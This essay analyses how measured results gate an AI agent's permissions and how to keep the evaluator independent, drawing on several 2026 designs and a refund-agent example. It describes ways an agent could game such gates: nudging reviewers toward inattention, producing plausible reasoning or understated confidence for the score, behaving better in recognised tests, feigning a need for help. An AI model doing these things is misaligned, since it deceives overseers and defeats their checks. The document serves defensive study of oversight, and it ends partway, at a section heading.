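# Keeping evaluation independent when measured outcomes decide what an AI system may do

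## How measured results come to decide permissions, and what independence means

An AI agent is a program, usually built on a large language model, that acts through other software by, for example, looking up records, sending messages or moving money. Somebody has to decide how much of this it may do without asking. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats that decision as a design choice, separate from what the agent is able to do. In *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a framework from the oil company ExxonMobil, the organisation sets the permitted level by weighing risk, reversibility and accountability, so a highly capable agent may still have to wait for approval at every step. Other designs tie the decision to measured performance. A rule that widens or narrows a system's permissions according to a measured result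 is a *gate*. Widening permissions is a *promotion*, and narrowing them is a *demotion*.

An online shop's AI customer-service agent might start out allowed only to draft refunds, with an employee checking each draft and paying the customer. After a run of good scores, it could issue refunds itself once an employee approves each one. After another good run, it could issue refunds of up to $200 without approval. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, describes a similar progression on its public-sector blog, with assist, supervised and autonomous modes. It reserves full autonomy for types of case in which the agent has shown sustained accuracy.

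In one turn of the loop, a customer writes that a kettle arrived broken. The agent finds the order, reads the policy and drafts a refund of $40. A person or program records the outcome, which might include the employee's edits to the draft, the payment and any later complaint. An *evaluator*, the person, body or program that produces the result the gate uses, scores the case as right or wrong. The gate then compares the score over many cases with a threshold, such as no more than two corrections in the last hundred drafts, and the permission changes or stays as it is. A promotion also changes what the shop can measure next, because once employees no longer edit the drafts, the shop stops getting the corrections it used to justify the promotion.

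### Who changes the permission

In some designs, software both reduces and restores an agent's authority. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) gives the example of a trading agent that passed its evaluation under normal market conditions. When the market breaks down, that evidence no longer applies, so the software restricts the agent to smaller positions, trades with human approval or recommendations only, even though the agent itself hasn't changed. Fresh evidence can restore its authority, up to a ceiling set beforehand by its principal (the person or organisation it acts for). Each change in authority gets a new version number, and a queued order fails if the version has changed since the system authorised it. Shajari tested the design only in simulated trading. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) likewise proposes automatically revocable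 standing permissions for agents whose reputation score exceeds a threshold, but only for routine tasks whose effects are easy to reverse.

An automatic gate reacts quickly. It also turns a false score directly into a wider permission, with nobody in between.

In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) let software demote an agent but require a human to promote it. The agent advances one skill at a time, from drafting actions to acting with approval to acting alone. Each promotion requires a low and falling rate of human corrections and a recorded human authorisation, while a fall in quality triggers demotion automatically. This asymmetry makes sense for refunds, since a mistaken demotion takes up some employee time, while a mistaken promotion loses money that the shop may not get back. How much the authorisation adds depends on what the person giving it sees. A manager who looks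 only at the correction rate has the same evidence as the software, and Weber and Taneja point out that a low rate may mean the reviewer has stopped checking. They recommend periodic *seeded checks*, which are cases with a known answer slipped into ordinary work.

Someone outside the company can also hold the authority to promote. Feng and colleagues propose *autonomy certificates*, which a third-party body would issue to an agent's developer to inform others how the agent behaves. In Utah's pilot of AI prescription renewals, a state office helps set the steps. An outside authority takes the final decision away from those who profit from it, but may still rely on them for everything leading up to that decision.

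Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, observe that the test results, error rates and histories used to justify more authority often come from the same session that would gain it. In their model, an agent's authority can shrink freely but can grow only on specified evidence, up to a ceiling that no evidence can raise. They conclude that if the agent can produce that evidence itself, the ceiling is the only security guarantee left. For the shop, this means that if the refund agent can influence its own score, the manager should plan from the first day as though it already had permission to pay out $200 on its own. A tighter guarantee requires something the agent cannot produce, such as an evaluator under separate control or a fresh human signature.

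### Four stages of measurement

In this section, the *judged system* is the AI system whose permissions are at stake, the *vendor* is the company that makes or sells it, and the *operator* is the organisation that uses it. Any of the three may be able to affect the result. In the governance proposal *SFA-Bench White Paper v1.0*, Neal (2026) argues that a system proposing a change to itself must not control the judge, the test conditions, the approval or the record. Dividing the measurement into roughly these stages is useful because each offers different opportunities to affect the result.

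**Choosing the measure and the threshold.** A measure can be accurate and still measure the wrong thing. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) discusses an employer whose software predicts well how long people stay in a job, and who reads a low forecast as a sign of poor diligence. The forecast's accuracy does not support that reading, since people also leave because of working conditions or better offers. In the refund case, the share of tickets closed without a complaint partly measures generosity with refunds. A vendor with a say in the choice could propose that measure, or could see 96 per cent in the pilot data and suggest a threshold of 95. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (Sion and April, 2026), a study of coding agents, proposes a defence in which people approve, before any code exists, a list of claims and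 the evidence each one needs, so that the builder cannot reshape the claims to fit the product.

**Recording outcomes.** *AgentEval* (2026) starts with a refund agent that reports success, and compares such reports with evidence that only the evaluator captures. The refund tasks in *An Alignment Benchmark for Enterprise Agents on Era by Eon* (2026) show why that evidence is needed. In one task, the user asks the agent to issue a goodwill credit and confirm it to the customer, but none of the agent's tools can issue a credit. In another, a large refund needs an approval from Finance that does not exist, and a reply is wrong if it claims that the agent has passed the request on. A log built from false replies in these tasks would show both cases as properly handled. A false record can also originate with the company, as in a further task where the operator instructs the agent never to tell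 customers that the shop has denied a refund, only that the request is with Finance.

*Who Can Make the Action Happen?* (2026) separates five powers over evidence: producing it, attesting to it, preserving it, suppressing it and making one version official. On that analysis, producing or attesting to one's own record does not by itself destroy independence. Independence is lost when the same party can also suppress contrary accounts and alone decides which account is official. A refund agent could therefore keep its own log, provided that the bank's payment records are preserved where the agent can't alter or delete them and somebody else decides which record is official.

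**Scoring.** *trajectory-judge* (2026) sets eight rules for a retail refund agent. The agent must, among other things, verify the customer's identity, read the item's policy, confirm eligibility before moving money, and refund exactly the authorised amount. An agent that skips the identity check may still, by luck, refund the right person, and a scorer that sees only the end result will pass the case. If the scorer is an *AI judge*, a language model that scores another system's output, the vendor could also tune the agent's replies to what the judge scores highly, which may not be what customers prefer. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) cautiously treats a learned judge's verdict as one piece of evidence and never as a permission in itself.

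Even when every score is accurate, a vendor can bias a decision by choosing which results to report and when to ask for the decision. It could report the best month of five, leave out a week, citing slow servers, or ask for a decision on the day the error rate dips below the threshold. This can happen without bad intent. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps a company's staff compare versions of a product on separate groups of users. The paper reports that the agent's eagerness to help can lead to p-hacking (trying analyses until one looks significant) unless the launch criteria are fixed in advance.

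### Four kinds of dependence

*Evaluator independence* means that neither the system being judged nor anyone who gains from its promotion can influence the result except through the system's real performance. It can fail through at least four kinds of dependence: financial, statistical, informational and causal. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades audits of AI agents from 0 to 3 on scales that correspond closely to the first three. It has no separate scale for causal dependence, so one needs to be added.

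Dependence is *financial* when the judged party picks or pays the evaluator. The vendor of the refund agent hires a testing firm to certify it, and the firm knows the vendor can hire a different one next year. On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scale, self-review scores 0, a second team in the same reporting line 1, a separate organisation paid by the audited party 2, and an auditor appointed and paid by a third party, with enforceable rights of access, 3. They place most of today's third-party algorithmic audits at 2. A similar problem arises in software, where Sion and April require that the software running a coding agent not start, configure or stop the verifier that checks the agent's work.

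Dependence is *informational* when the judged party supplies the records, as when the testing firm scores transcripts that the vendor exported. Ghanem and Al-Bander grade evidence by who could have altered it unnoticed. An agent's own account ranks lowest. The provider's logs rank higher because the agent cannot reach them, though the operator or the provider can rewrite them. Next are signed logs with an outside witness, which expose later changes. Records made inside hardware that can prove which program produced them rank highest.

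*Causal* dependence arises when the system's own actions alter the measure. If the refund agent pays every doubtful claim, complaints fall and its satisfaction score rises. If it hands awkward customers to a human colleague, only easy cases stay on its record. An audit of the log would find no false entries in either case. Mukundan and colleagues describe a related gap in hiring, where employers observe performance mainly for the people they hired. Similarly, the shop hears about a wrongly refused refund only when the customer persists.

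*Statistical* dependence means that system and evaluator share errors. If each misses a given kind of fault with probability p, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, both miss it with probability p² + ρp(1 − p). When p is 10 per cent, 1 per cent of such faults get through if the misses are uncorrelated, and 10 per cent if they are perfectly correlated, in which case the evaluator adds nothing. Ghanem and Al-Bander derive a correlation of about 0.44, which would let about 5 per cent through, from an earlier measurement in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth roughly two independent votes. They call applying this figure to audits indicative only, because those judges were scoring generated text.

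In a real case involving refunds, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, let an AI agent called Claudius run a small shop and later put a second agent, Seymour, over it as chief executive. Discounts then fell by about 80 per cent. Seymour denied more than a hundred of Claudius's requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many, and the number of refunds tripled. Leanings shared by the two agents would explain this pattern, but so would vague instructions, and the two explanations cannot be distinguished using these figures.

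Statistical dependence fits the definition of independence less neatly than the others, because it can do harm without anyone exerting influence. It still belongs on the list because faults the evaluator cannot see go uncounted, and a vendor who knows which model does the judging knows where to find them. Ghanem and Al-Bander give an audit the lowest of its three grades, so an auditor who runs the audited company's own model on self-reported logs gets 0, even if a regulator appointed the auditor. Their estimates of how many faults each set-up would catch rest on declared values rather than measurements, but the case for a weakest-link rule does not need them, because an interested party will exploit whichever of the three is weakest.

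### An independent evaluator can be wrong

Independence removes one source of error, the influence of people with a stake in the answer. An outside firm with no ties to the vendor may still miss a refund that went to the wrong account if it receives two hundred transcripts but can't see the payment system. The vendor's own engineers, who can see the payments, might catch it.

Sion and April had a coding agent build three small software services, with five runs of each, and had separate AI verifiers write tests for them. A verifier that used the same model as the builder, but started from a fresh context without the builder's notes, caught 95.4 per cent of the planted faults, against 85.1 per cent for the builder's own tests. This is evidence for separating verification from building. A verifier from a different provider, nominally more independent, caught only 85.1 per cent, but with one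 pair of models, the comparison cannot separate the effect of the provider from that of the model's ability.

Problems arose when they used the verifiers' evidence as a release gate. All the finished programs were correct, but the gate based on the better verifier's raw evidence blocked 14 of the 15, while the builder's own tests blocked none. Six of the blocks came from a defect in the test equipment, which ran certain tests without the inputs they needed and counted each as a failure. The gate still blocked 8 of the 15 when those tests were run properly, and 2 when only valid tests were used. The defect was discovered because the builder correctly rejected the complaints against its code. A gate therefore needs a way for the judged party to dispute a result without being able to change it. It remains unknown whether this gate would have stopped a bad program, since all the programs were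 correct.

Keeping the records properly does not prevent this sort of error either. Ghanem and Al-Bander describe a service that read 3,413 public web addresses and set aside 82 because it might have read only part of the page. For 74 of those, it had received exactly the maximum number of bytes it could read. A digital fingerprint of such a page is genuine, and an outside witness can vouch for it, but it covers only the part that was read. Ghanem and Al-Bander write that a high independence grade on a badly designed audit only makes irrelevant evidence well attested.

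### What a randomised comparison adds

A track record shows how a system did on the cases it had, under the permissions it had, but a promotion depends on how it will do on new cases with broader permissions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026), which describes AI agents for running scientific computing jobs, calls for evidence that an agent carries out a class of actions reliably without human correction before those actions can go ahead unattended. Results from the approval stage don't show this directly, because an employee reviewed every action. The shop can count how often employees changed a draft, which helps, but the count depends on how carefully they read.

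Comparing the agent's unattended cases with its supervised ones does not settle the matter, because the two groups of cases usually differ. The error rates below are invented for illustration.

| | Easy claims wrong | Hard claims wrong | Share of hard claims | All claims wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With approval | 0.5% | 5% | 50% | 2.75% |
| Agent alone | 1% | 10% | 10% | 1.9% |

The agent makes mistakes twice as often on both easy and hard claims when it works without approval, yet its overall record looks better because those claims are mostly easy. If the shop assigned claims by lot, so that about 30 per cent were hard in each group, the error rates would be 1.85 per cent with approval and 3.7 per cent without. Random assignment balances the difficulty of the claims and also the features nobody thought to record. It also lets the shop measure the effect of the permission itself, including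 how customers and staff respond to it. Mukundan and colleagues argue that, for scoring systems in general, accurate prediction does not show that acting on the predictions improves outcomes.

*Who May Overrule the Agent?* (2026) simulates a design close to this one. In its experiments, changing the scope of an AI reviewer's authority changed what the whole system did, even though the reviewer's behaviour was held fixed. The experiments used two compressed open-weight models choosing among seven options in a table, a setting very different from a refund desk. The two models also responded in opposite ways to a change of interface, so a result for one agent may not carry over to another.

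Drawing lots does not make the evaluator independent. If the vendor's software runs the lottery, or if the agent first decides which claims are suitable, hard claims can leave the unattended group before anyone counts them. The shop should draw the lot before the agent reads the claim, and keep the claim in its assigned group even if the agent later hands it to a person. If employees log the errors in the supervised group and the agent logs its own in the other, the comparison will partly measure differences in record-keeping. Both groups need the same outside source of evidence, such as the payment ledger together with a sample of customers contacted by someone other than the vendor, including customers whose claims the agent refused.

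## Published designs for gates, and who controls each measurement in them

Three gate designs from 2026 are detailed enough to trace a measurement from a single piece of work to a change in permission. One counts human corrections, one combines five measures into a score, and one checks whether earlier test results still apply to the current system. The judged system or its vendor can affect the result in all three, but at different stages.

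### Promotion by falling corrections

The Digital Apprentice, designed by Weber and Taneja of the company Pheo, tracks each skill separately, so a refund agent could answer delivery questions on its own while its refunds still wait for approval. Before drafting anything, the agent observes conversations between people for a set number of sessions. A human can then authorise the first tier, the sandbox, where a supervisor reviews every draft. The approval tier follows, and in the top tier people step in only for exceptions.

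The main measure is the correction rate, the share of outputs in a window of consecutive outputs that a human had to correct. From the sandbox upwards, a skill gains a tier only if it meets all of these conditions:

- the correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier;
- the rate is at or below a threshold;
- where a validated quality scorer exists, a set share of the outputs reaches an acceptable score;
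- a human has recorded an authorisation.

The software demotes a skill if the correction rate passes an upper limit or if new cases differ too much from those the agent knows. The skill must then meet every condition again and receive a new authorisation. Weber and Taneja do not specify the length of the window or the thresholds.

Under the improvement condition, an agent can never earn a promotion for a skill that needs no corrections from the start, because its correction rate is always zero and cannot fall. A single correction in the first window would make the skill eligible in the fourth, but it would lose eligibility in the fifth because the second window was clean. A vendor who understood the rule would therefore want the agent to make an early mistake. Requiring only that the rate has not risen would let a flawless skill meet the condition. If an agent steadily needs correction in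 4 per cent of its outputs and each window holds 50, it will meet the original condition by chance about 40 per cent of the time, without improving.

When quality falls, the control software also has to identify the cause. Weber and Taneja distinguish three: the professional's own method has changed, the agent has got worse, or the evaluation criteria have shifted. The remedy is a rollback and more frequent review if the agent has got worse, or revising the criteria and recalculating the baseline for past scores if the criteria have shifted. A vendor whose software makes this diagnosis could blame the criteria for a decline that the agent caused.

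### The reviewer's catch rate

The correction rate counts only the errors the reviewer catches, which may be far fewer than the agent makes. If the reviewer never alters a correct output, the recorded correction rate is r = e × c, where e is the agent's true error rate and c is the share of errors the reviewer catches. The invented figures below show how the inattention Weber and Taneja warn about lowers the recorded rate for an agent that makes 8 errors in every 50 outputs and never improves.

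| Window | Errors in 50 outputs | Share the reviewer catches | Corrections | Recorded rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | All | 8 | 16% |
| 2 | 8 | Three quarters | 6 | 12% |
| 3 | 8 | Half | 4 | 8% |
| 4 | 8 | A quarter | 2 | 4% |

With a threshold of 5 per cent, the fourth window passes. It also easily meets the improvement condition, because growing inattention lowers the recorded rate just as learning would. A manager who saw only the last column would think the agent had cut its errors by three quarters and would promote it, although it still gets about one output in six wrong.

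Automatic demotion is unlikely to undo the mistake, because it relies on the same rate. In the top tier, people step in only for exceptions, so they would probably record even fewer corrections while the errors continued. The other trigger for demotion, unfamiliar cases, doesn't depend on the reviewer, but it would miss errors in familiar cases.

The reviewer's lapses can also make the agent worse. The system stores human decisions as examples that steer later outputs, and it gives an acceptance the same full weight as a correction. In the fourth window the reviewer accepts six wrong outputs, and the system then treats each one as an example of good work with a weight of 1.0. The pilot gave a comparison made by an AI judge a weight of 0.35.

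An agent might even encourage the inattention. Feng and colleagues list this as an open problem for agents that need only a user's approval. If such an agent's aims conflicted with its user's, it could gradually persuade a disengaged user to approve risky actions. The system being judged would then itself be lowering c.

The quality scorer offers some protection. With 8 wrong outputs in 50, at most 84 per cent are acceptable, so a scorer that recognised the errors would block a promotion that required 95 per cent. But the condition applies only where there is a scorer, and one validated against the same reviewer's approvals could miss the same errors as the reviewer.

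The shop could estimate c with seeded checks. It would take ordinary refund drafts, put a known error such as a wrong amount into each, and add them to the reviewer's queue, blocking payment in case the reviewer misses one. If the reviewer catches 10 out of 40, the catch rate is 25 per cent, and dividing the recorded error rate of 4 per cent by 0.25 gives a true error rate of 16 per cent. This estimate is rough because it rests on only forty checks. The plausible range for the true error rate is about 10 to 28 per cent, but even the low end is twice the threshold.

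This calculation assumes that the seeded errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. If the seeded ones were so easy to spot that the reviewer caught 80 per cent of them, the same recorded rate would convert to 5 per cent and the skill would pass. The vendor should therefore not write the seeded errors. The operator or an outside evaluator could write them instead, based on errors the agent has made. Weber and Taneja want operators to monitor the reviewer's attention, but their formal promotion condition has no term for it. Comparing r/c, rather than r, with the threshold would add such a term.

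The pilot tested a different part of the design. A Qwen model answered 40 to 60 prompts in each arm, and a Gemma model scored the answers from 0 to 1 on six qualities, including fit with the professional's method, use of approved sources and safety. The average was 0.717 when the system only retrieved source material, and 0.957 after a structured onboarding that turned the material into guidance on method and style. When the topic changed, the average fell to 0.930, and the score for giving a clear next step was 0.770. A technique that merges several candidate answers raised the average to 0.957 and the next-step score to 0.905.

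Weber and Taneja acknowledge that an AI judge produced these scores on a single body of text, before any human check, and that they report no confidence intervals, significance tests or agreement between raters. The judge that ranked the candidate answers also scored the winners. Choosing the highest of several scores raises the average even when the scores are random, so some of the rise from 0.717 to 0.780 from picking the best of several answers may reflect the selection alone. The pilot did not test the promotion rule, so there is no evidence yet on whether skills that pass it do well with less supervision.

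### A weighted score, enforced outside the agent

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes a gate based on a score from 0 to 100, which software calculates from the agent's last 50 actions. Accuracy makes up 25 per cent of the score, safety, consistency and compliance 20 per cent each, and efficiency 15 per cent. Consistency means a steady pattern of tool use, and compliance covers both respect for guardrails and the quality of the agent's reasoning before it acts.

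Every new agent starts in the lowest of four tiers, however well it did in tests. To move up, it must keep its score above the next tier's entry mark for a whole window. The entry mark is 5 points above the bottom of the tier's range, while demotion happens at the bottom, so an agent near a boundary doesn't keep switching between tiers. AWS doesn't mention human sign-off for promotion. The last column below is calculated from AWS's weights, assuming accuracy is the percentage of tasks the agent gets right.

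| Tier | What the agent may do | Score range | Score to enter | Accuracy needed to enter if all else is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | Read and list | 0–40 | None | None |
| T2 | Also write; a human approves high-risk actions | 41–70 | 46 | None |
| T3 | Execute and modify; software flags anomalies for review | 71–90 | 76 | 4% |
| T4 | Everything, with an audit afterwards | 91–100 | 96 | 84% |

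An agent with full marks on the other four measures already has 75 points. It could enter T3 while getting nearly all its tasks wrong, and it could keep full access in T4 with an accuracy of 64 per cent. In practice, an agent that failed so often would probably lose points elsewhere too, but a refund agent could follow every procedure, use the same tools in the same order, and still misread the policy. AWS sets a separate floor for safety so that good results on other measures can't hide a dangerous one, and accuracy needs a floor as well.

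The record may also come from a different kind of work than the agent is being cleared to do. In T1 the agent can only read and list, but a good score there earns it permission to write. Weber and Taneja avoid part of this problem by keeping a separate record for each skill.

The enforcement of tiers is stronger than the scoring. A gateway sits between the agent and its tools, and a policy engine outside the agent's process checks every call. In T1, a rule forbids the agent to write, execute or delete. Promotion removes the rule and demotion restores it. The engine refuses a call if any rule forbids it or no rule permits it. The gateway also leaves forbidden tools off the list it gives the agent. As long as every route to the tools runs through the gateway, an agent can't use a tool above its tier, even if it ignores its instructions or follows an attacker's.

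None of this protects the measurement, because the gateway applies whatever tier the score produces, and part of the score depends on what the agent says about itself. One check is whether the agent gave its reasoning before it acted. This counts towards compliance, which is worth up to 20 points, the same number that T3 spans. A model can learn to write plausible reasons for whatever it was going to do. Another check compares the agent's stated confidence with its past accuracy and penalises overconfident failures at twice the normal rate, which gives the agent a reason to understate its confidence.

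These checks run inside the agent's own process. AWS calls them first-pass filters and relies on the outside policy engine to stop dangerous calls they miss. It describes no similar safeguard for the promotion score, which the checks also affect. An operator could protect the score by leaving stated confidence and reasoning out of it and using them only to block or flag individual actions.

Other inputs come from outside the agent. The software inserts seeded cases, which AWS calls honeypots, into a small share of the agent's traffic. These cases test the agent, whereas the seeded checks in the Digital Apprentice test the reviewer. The software checks which tools the agent calls and in what order, and ignores the wording of its answer, so the agent can't pass just by giving a persuasive answer. The test doesn't work if the agent can tell a seeded case from a real one. AWS keeps the results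 out of the production metrics but feeds them back to the scoring engine, and it doesn't state how a failure affects the agent's permissions.

Operators' decisions cap an agent's safety score. If they reject 30 per cent of the actions it proposes, the score can't exceed 70. Safety makes up a fifth of the total, so an agent with otherwise perfect scores can still total 94. That is enough to move from T2 to T3, where high-risk actions no longer wait for a human, unless the safety floor, for which AWS gives no figure, is above 70. The cap also has no effect if operators approve every action without reading it.

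In T3, people review only the anomalies that software flags. The design in *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) goes further. Cheaper models sort and screen clinical material, stronger models examine the doubtful cases, and people see only those that remain unresolved or carry high stakes. This protects reviewers from too many false alarms, which would make their supervision worse. But an error that all the models miss may never reach a person, and so never enter the agent's record. Sending reviewers a random sample of unflagged cases along with the flagged ones would show how often this happens.

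Zabolotnii and colleagues allow an AI system limited direct participation in clinical operations only after "convincing confirmation of safe and stable behavior". Under this standard, whoever has to be convinced decides how much evidence is enough. The AWS pattern uses explicit numbers, but its weights, thresholds and evaluation criteria are all configuration settings, so anyone allowed to edit them can promote the agent by lowering a threshold.

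AWS sells the gateway, policy engine and evaluation service that the pattern uses, and offers the weights and tier boundaries as a starting template. It reports no deployments, error rates or comparisons with other gates. Its description explains how to build such a system but gives no evidence that an agent with a score of 96 will work safely with full access.

Under the pattern, each change to the agent's prompt, configuration or tool definitions triggers a test on cases with known answers, some of which are designed to trick the agent. A single unauthorised tool call in those adversarial cases blocks the release. But the trust record belongs to the agent, and AWS describes no reset when a new version goes live, so a new version could start with permissions that its predecessor earned.

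### Evidence about the system as it now is

Shajari counts evidence only if it is valid (authentic and unexpired) and applicable to present conditions. Evidence can stop being applicable when the system changes, as well as when a market breaks down. If a shop tests its refund agent in March and the supplier replaces the underlying model in April, the March report is still authentic but no longer applies, because it describes the agent before the change.

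Evidence that passes both tests can support specific claims, for example that the model is reliable or that the risk controls work. A policy then converts the supported claims into permissions, never above the principal's ceiling. The permissions have separate dimensions, such as the type of action, the amount, the degree of autonomy and the need for approval, so an agent that has proved good at analysing shares doesn't automatically gain the right to trade them. In the example profile, one test report supports claims about the model and its strategy only while the market is normal or moderately disturbed, the price data are no more than 30 seconds old and the model is the version tested.

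In Shajari's trading simulation, the principal's ceiling was $30,000 per order, and under normal conditions the policy let the agent place live orders of up to $10,000 on its own. When the market entered an unfamiliar state, the limit fell to $1,000, and the agent could only propose orders for a practice account. Its authority came back when normal conditions returned. A change of model also reduced its authority, while a change to the dashboard's colour theme had no effect. After a reduction, the test presented an order that the system had authorised earlier, and the gateway rejected it before it reached the simulated broker.

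Another test applied two policies to the same evidence after the same change in conditions. The cautious policy cut the limit to $1,000 and ended live trading, while the more tolerant one let the agent keep placing live orders by itself, up to $5,000. The permission therefore depends on the policy as well as the evidence, so a vendor that supplies a default policy strongly influences the outcome even if it has no role in the measurements.

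These results show that the software follows its rules. Shajari, who has two pending patent applications in this area, designed the framework, the software and the scenarios, and acknowledges that the tests are not independent validation. The tests fed each change directly to the software, so they don't measure how often a monitor would miss a real change. The system checks only declared dependencies, so it would treat an unlisted harmful change the same way it treated the new colour theme. The agent's authority shrank and recovered in the tests but never grew in stages from a lower starting point, so promotion on new evidence remains untested.

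It therefore matters who decides what a piece of evidence covers. Under Shajari's design, an agent can keep its earlier authority after an update if the evidence explicitly covers the changed system and the policy accepts that evidence. If agents had to start again after every small change, a frequently updated one would struggle to earn authority. But the rule also gives a vendor a reason to describe its tests as covering all minor updates, so someone other than the vendor should decide which updates count as minor.

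Shajari lets the governed agent ask for wider authority but not decide whether the evidence for it is sufficient. The agent's behaviour may become evidence once something outside the agent has recorded the outcome. Evidence for a promotion should come from, or at least be corroborated by, sources such as protected logs, practice-trading records, hidden tests and human review. Any change that permits even one request the agent could not make before has to satisfy the promotion policy, even if the change narrows other permissions. This prevents the agent from bypassing the policy by trading a permission it doesn't need for a new one.

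Shajari defines independence to mean that the agent can't unilaterally certify its own evidence or authorise its own promotion. This doesn't require a separate organisation, so a vendor's test team would meet the standard even though the vendor profits from the promotion and could influence the measurement.

Shajari also lists threats that the tests leave out. An attacker might forge, withhold or delay evidence, or compromise the evaluator. Shared infrastructure, administrators or data can undermine a formal separation. An agent that recognises a test might behave better in it than in real work, so evidence that is authentic, current and applicable could still overstate the agent's reliability. Shajari suggests also requiring evidence to represent behaviour in use, but leaves this to future research.

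Someone could also manipulate the evidence to get an agent demoted. In the AWS pattern, software looks for known phrases that attackers use to give an agent false instructions. A single match blocks the action and lowers the agent's trust score, and the pattern demotes an agent as soon as it detects such an attack. A customer who put one of these phrases in a message might therefore get the refund agent demoted by a tier, if the agent copied the text into a tool call. Shajari proposes that a confirmed integrity failure should reduce authority at once, while ambiguous reports may need corroboration. Waiting for corroboration delays demotion, so an operator has to weigh the harm from a faulty agent against the harm from false alarms.

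### A certificate from a third party

Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates, which would move the evaluation to another organisation. A certificate states the highest level of autonomy at which an agent can operate with a given model, prompts and tools, in a given environment. The five levels are named after the user's role. At the lowest level, the user is an operator who directs the work. At successively higher levels, the user is a collaborator, a consultant, an approver and finally an observer, who can only watch and switch the agent off.

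The developer gives the certifying body a working copy of the agent and an *autonomy case*, an argument with evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The body then runs private evaluations. It issues the certificate if the agent passes, and otherwise asks for a new version of the agent or the case. A change to the agent's specifications or environment can invalidate the certificate. The developer must then apply again, though minor updates get a quicker review. This rule resembles the requirement that evidence be applicable, except that a person or body outside the company reviews the change.

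Feng and colleagues suggest finding an agent's level through an *assisted evaluation*. The agent first tries a set of tasks alone. If it doesn't reach the required success rate, a standby user helps more in each later round, first by giving approvals, then by giving advice and preferences, then by collaborating more closely. The least help the agent needs to reach that rate determines its level. The user, who can be a person or another AI agent, also keeps the log used to classify the agent. An agent that needs the most help goes through five rounds, so an evaluator may prefer to start at the expected level and work from there.

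Private tests remove much of the recording and scoring from the developer's control. The developer still partly controls the choice of measure, because it writes the autonomy case, and the body checks whether the agent meets the objectives in that case. The developer also supplies the copy for testing and must report changes to the agent. The body would need to trust the developer less if it bought the agent through the same channel as customers and retested it without notice.

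The level can mislead because it describes how independently of its user the agent works, not how well. An agent at the approver level might ask its user to approve every consequential refund and still propose the wrong amounts. An agent could also appear less autonomous than it is by asking for help it doesn't need. A developer may find that useful, since Feng and colleagues expect agents at the two highest levels to face more rigorous evaluation of their long-term planning.

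They report no trial of the scheme. The issuers they have in mind include government agencies such as the UK AI Security Institute, nonprofits such as the evaluation organisation METR, and commercial companies, but they do not specify who would choose or pay the issuer. If the developer does both, the issuer still depends on it financially.

### Control at each stage

The table shows who controls each stage in the four designs, and where the system being judged or its vendor could still affect the result. The last column covers choosing which results to report, choosing when to ask for a decision, and making the decision. None of the designs settles who appoints and pays the evaluator.

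| Design | Measure and threshold | Recording outcomes | Scoring | Reporting and decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Apprentice (Weber and Taneja) | The professional helps define the quality criteria; thresholds are open. A poor start helps a skill pass. | The reviewer's corrections. Inattention lowers the count, and the agent may encourage it. | Human corrections, with an AI judge or other scorer where one exists. | A human promotes. Software demotes, largely on the same correction rate. |
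| Graduated autonomy (AWS) | The operator's settings, with the vendor's template as a start. | The gateway and other software log actions. The agent supplies its reasoning and confidence. | Software, partly inside the agent's process. Seeded cases and operators' rejections come from outside. | Software, from the score. Anyone who can edit the settings can change the result. |
| Continuous authorisation (Shajari) | The principal sets the ceiling. Authorised parties set the policy, which a vendor may draft. | Protected logs and outside tests. The design assumes that nobody forges or withholds evidence. | Any evaluator, including the vendor's own. | Software, under a promotion policy. A broad claim about what a test covers keeps old evidence in use. |
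| Autonomy certificates (Feng and colleagues) | The developer writes the objectives in the autonomy case. | The certifying body's tests, on a copy from the developer. | The certifying body. | The certifying body decides. The developer chooses when to apply and may try again. |

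## The statistics of a gate: sample size, repeated testing and selective reporting

A vendor that chooses when to request a decision, how often to request one, or which version to submit can gain permission for its system through a lucky run, even when every score is accurate. Statistical theory shows how large this effect is and how much extra evidence is needed to offset it.

### How much a clean record shows

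Suppose a shop will let its refund agent pay customers unattended only if the agent gets fewer than 2 per cent of refunds wrong, and the agent has just handled 50 without an error. An agent with a true error rate of p gets n cases in a row right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. At an error rate of 5.8 per cent, the probability of 50 clean cases is 5 per cent, so the record rules out rates above 5.8 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. It doesn't rule out lower rates that are still above the shop's limit. An agent that gets 4 per cent of refunds wrong would produce the same record about one time in eight.

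The highest error rate that n clean cases leave possible at this confidence level is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n.

| Cases, all clean | Highest error rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 149 | 2.0% |
| 250 | 1.2% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If no errors occur, the 50 actions in AWS's scoring window correspond to the first row, and the 250 cases in Utah's prescription pilot correspond to the third. The shop needs 149 cases without an error.

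A test that allows no errors often fails good agents. An agent with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent, a quarter of the 2 per cent limit, would complete 149 cases without an error only 47 per cent of the time. If the shop plans for 236 cases and allows one error, the good agent's chance of passing rises to 67 per cent, while an agent at the limit still has no more than a 5 per cent chance. The vendor of a good agent therefore has reason to want a longer test.

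These figures are valid only if the shop fixed the number of cases in advance, the cases resemble the work the agent will do after promotion, and each case is an independent trial. Cases in a shop are often not independent. If 250 claims arrived in 25 batches of ten similar ones, with a correlation of 0.2 between errors in a batch, the standard correction would count them as about 89 independent claims. The limit would then rise from 1.2 per cent to roughly 3.3 per cent.

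### Asking again and again

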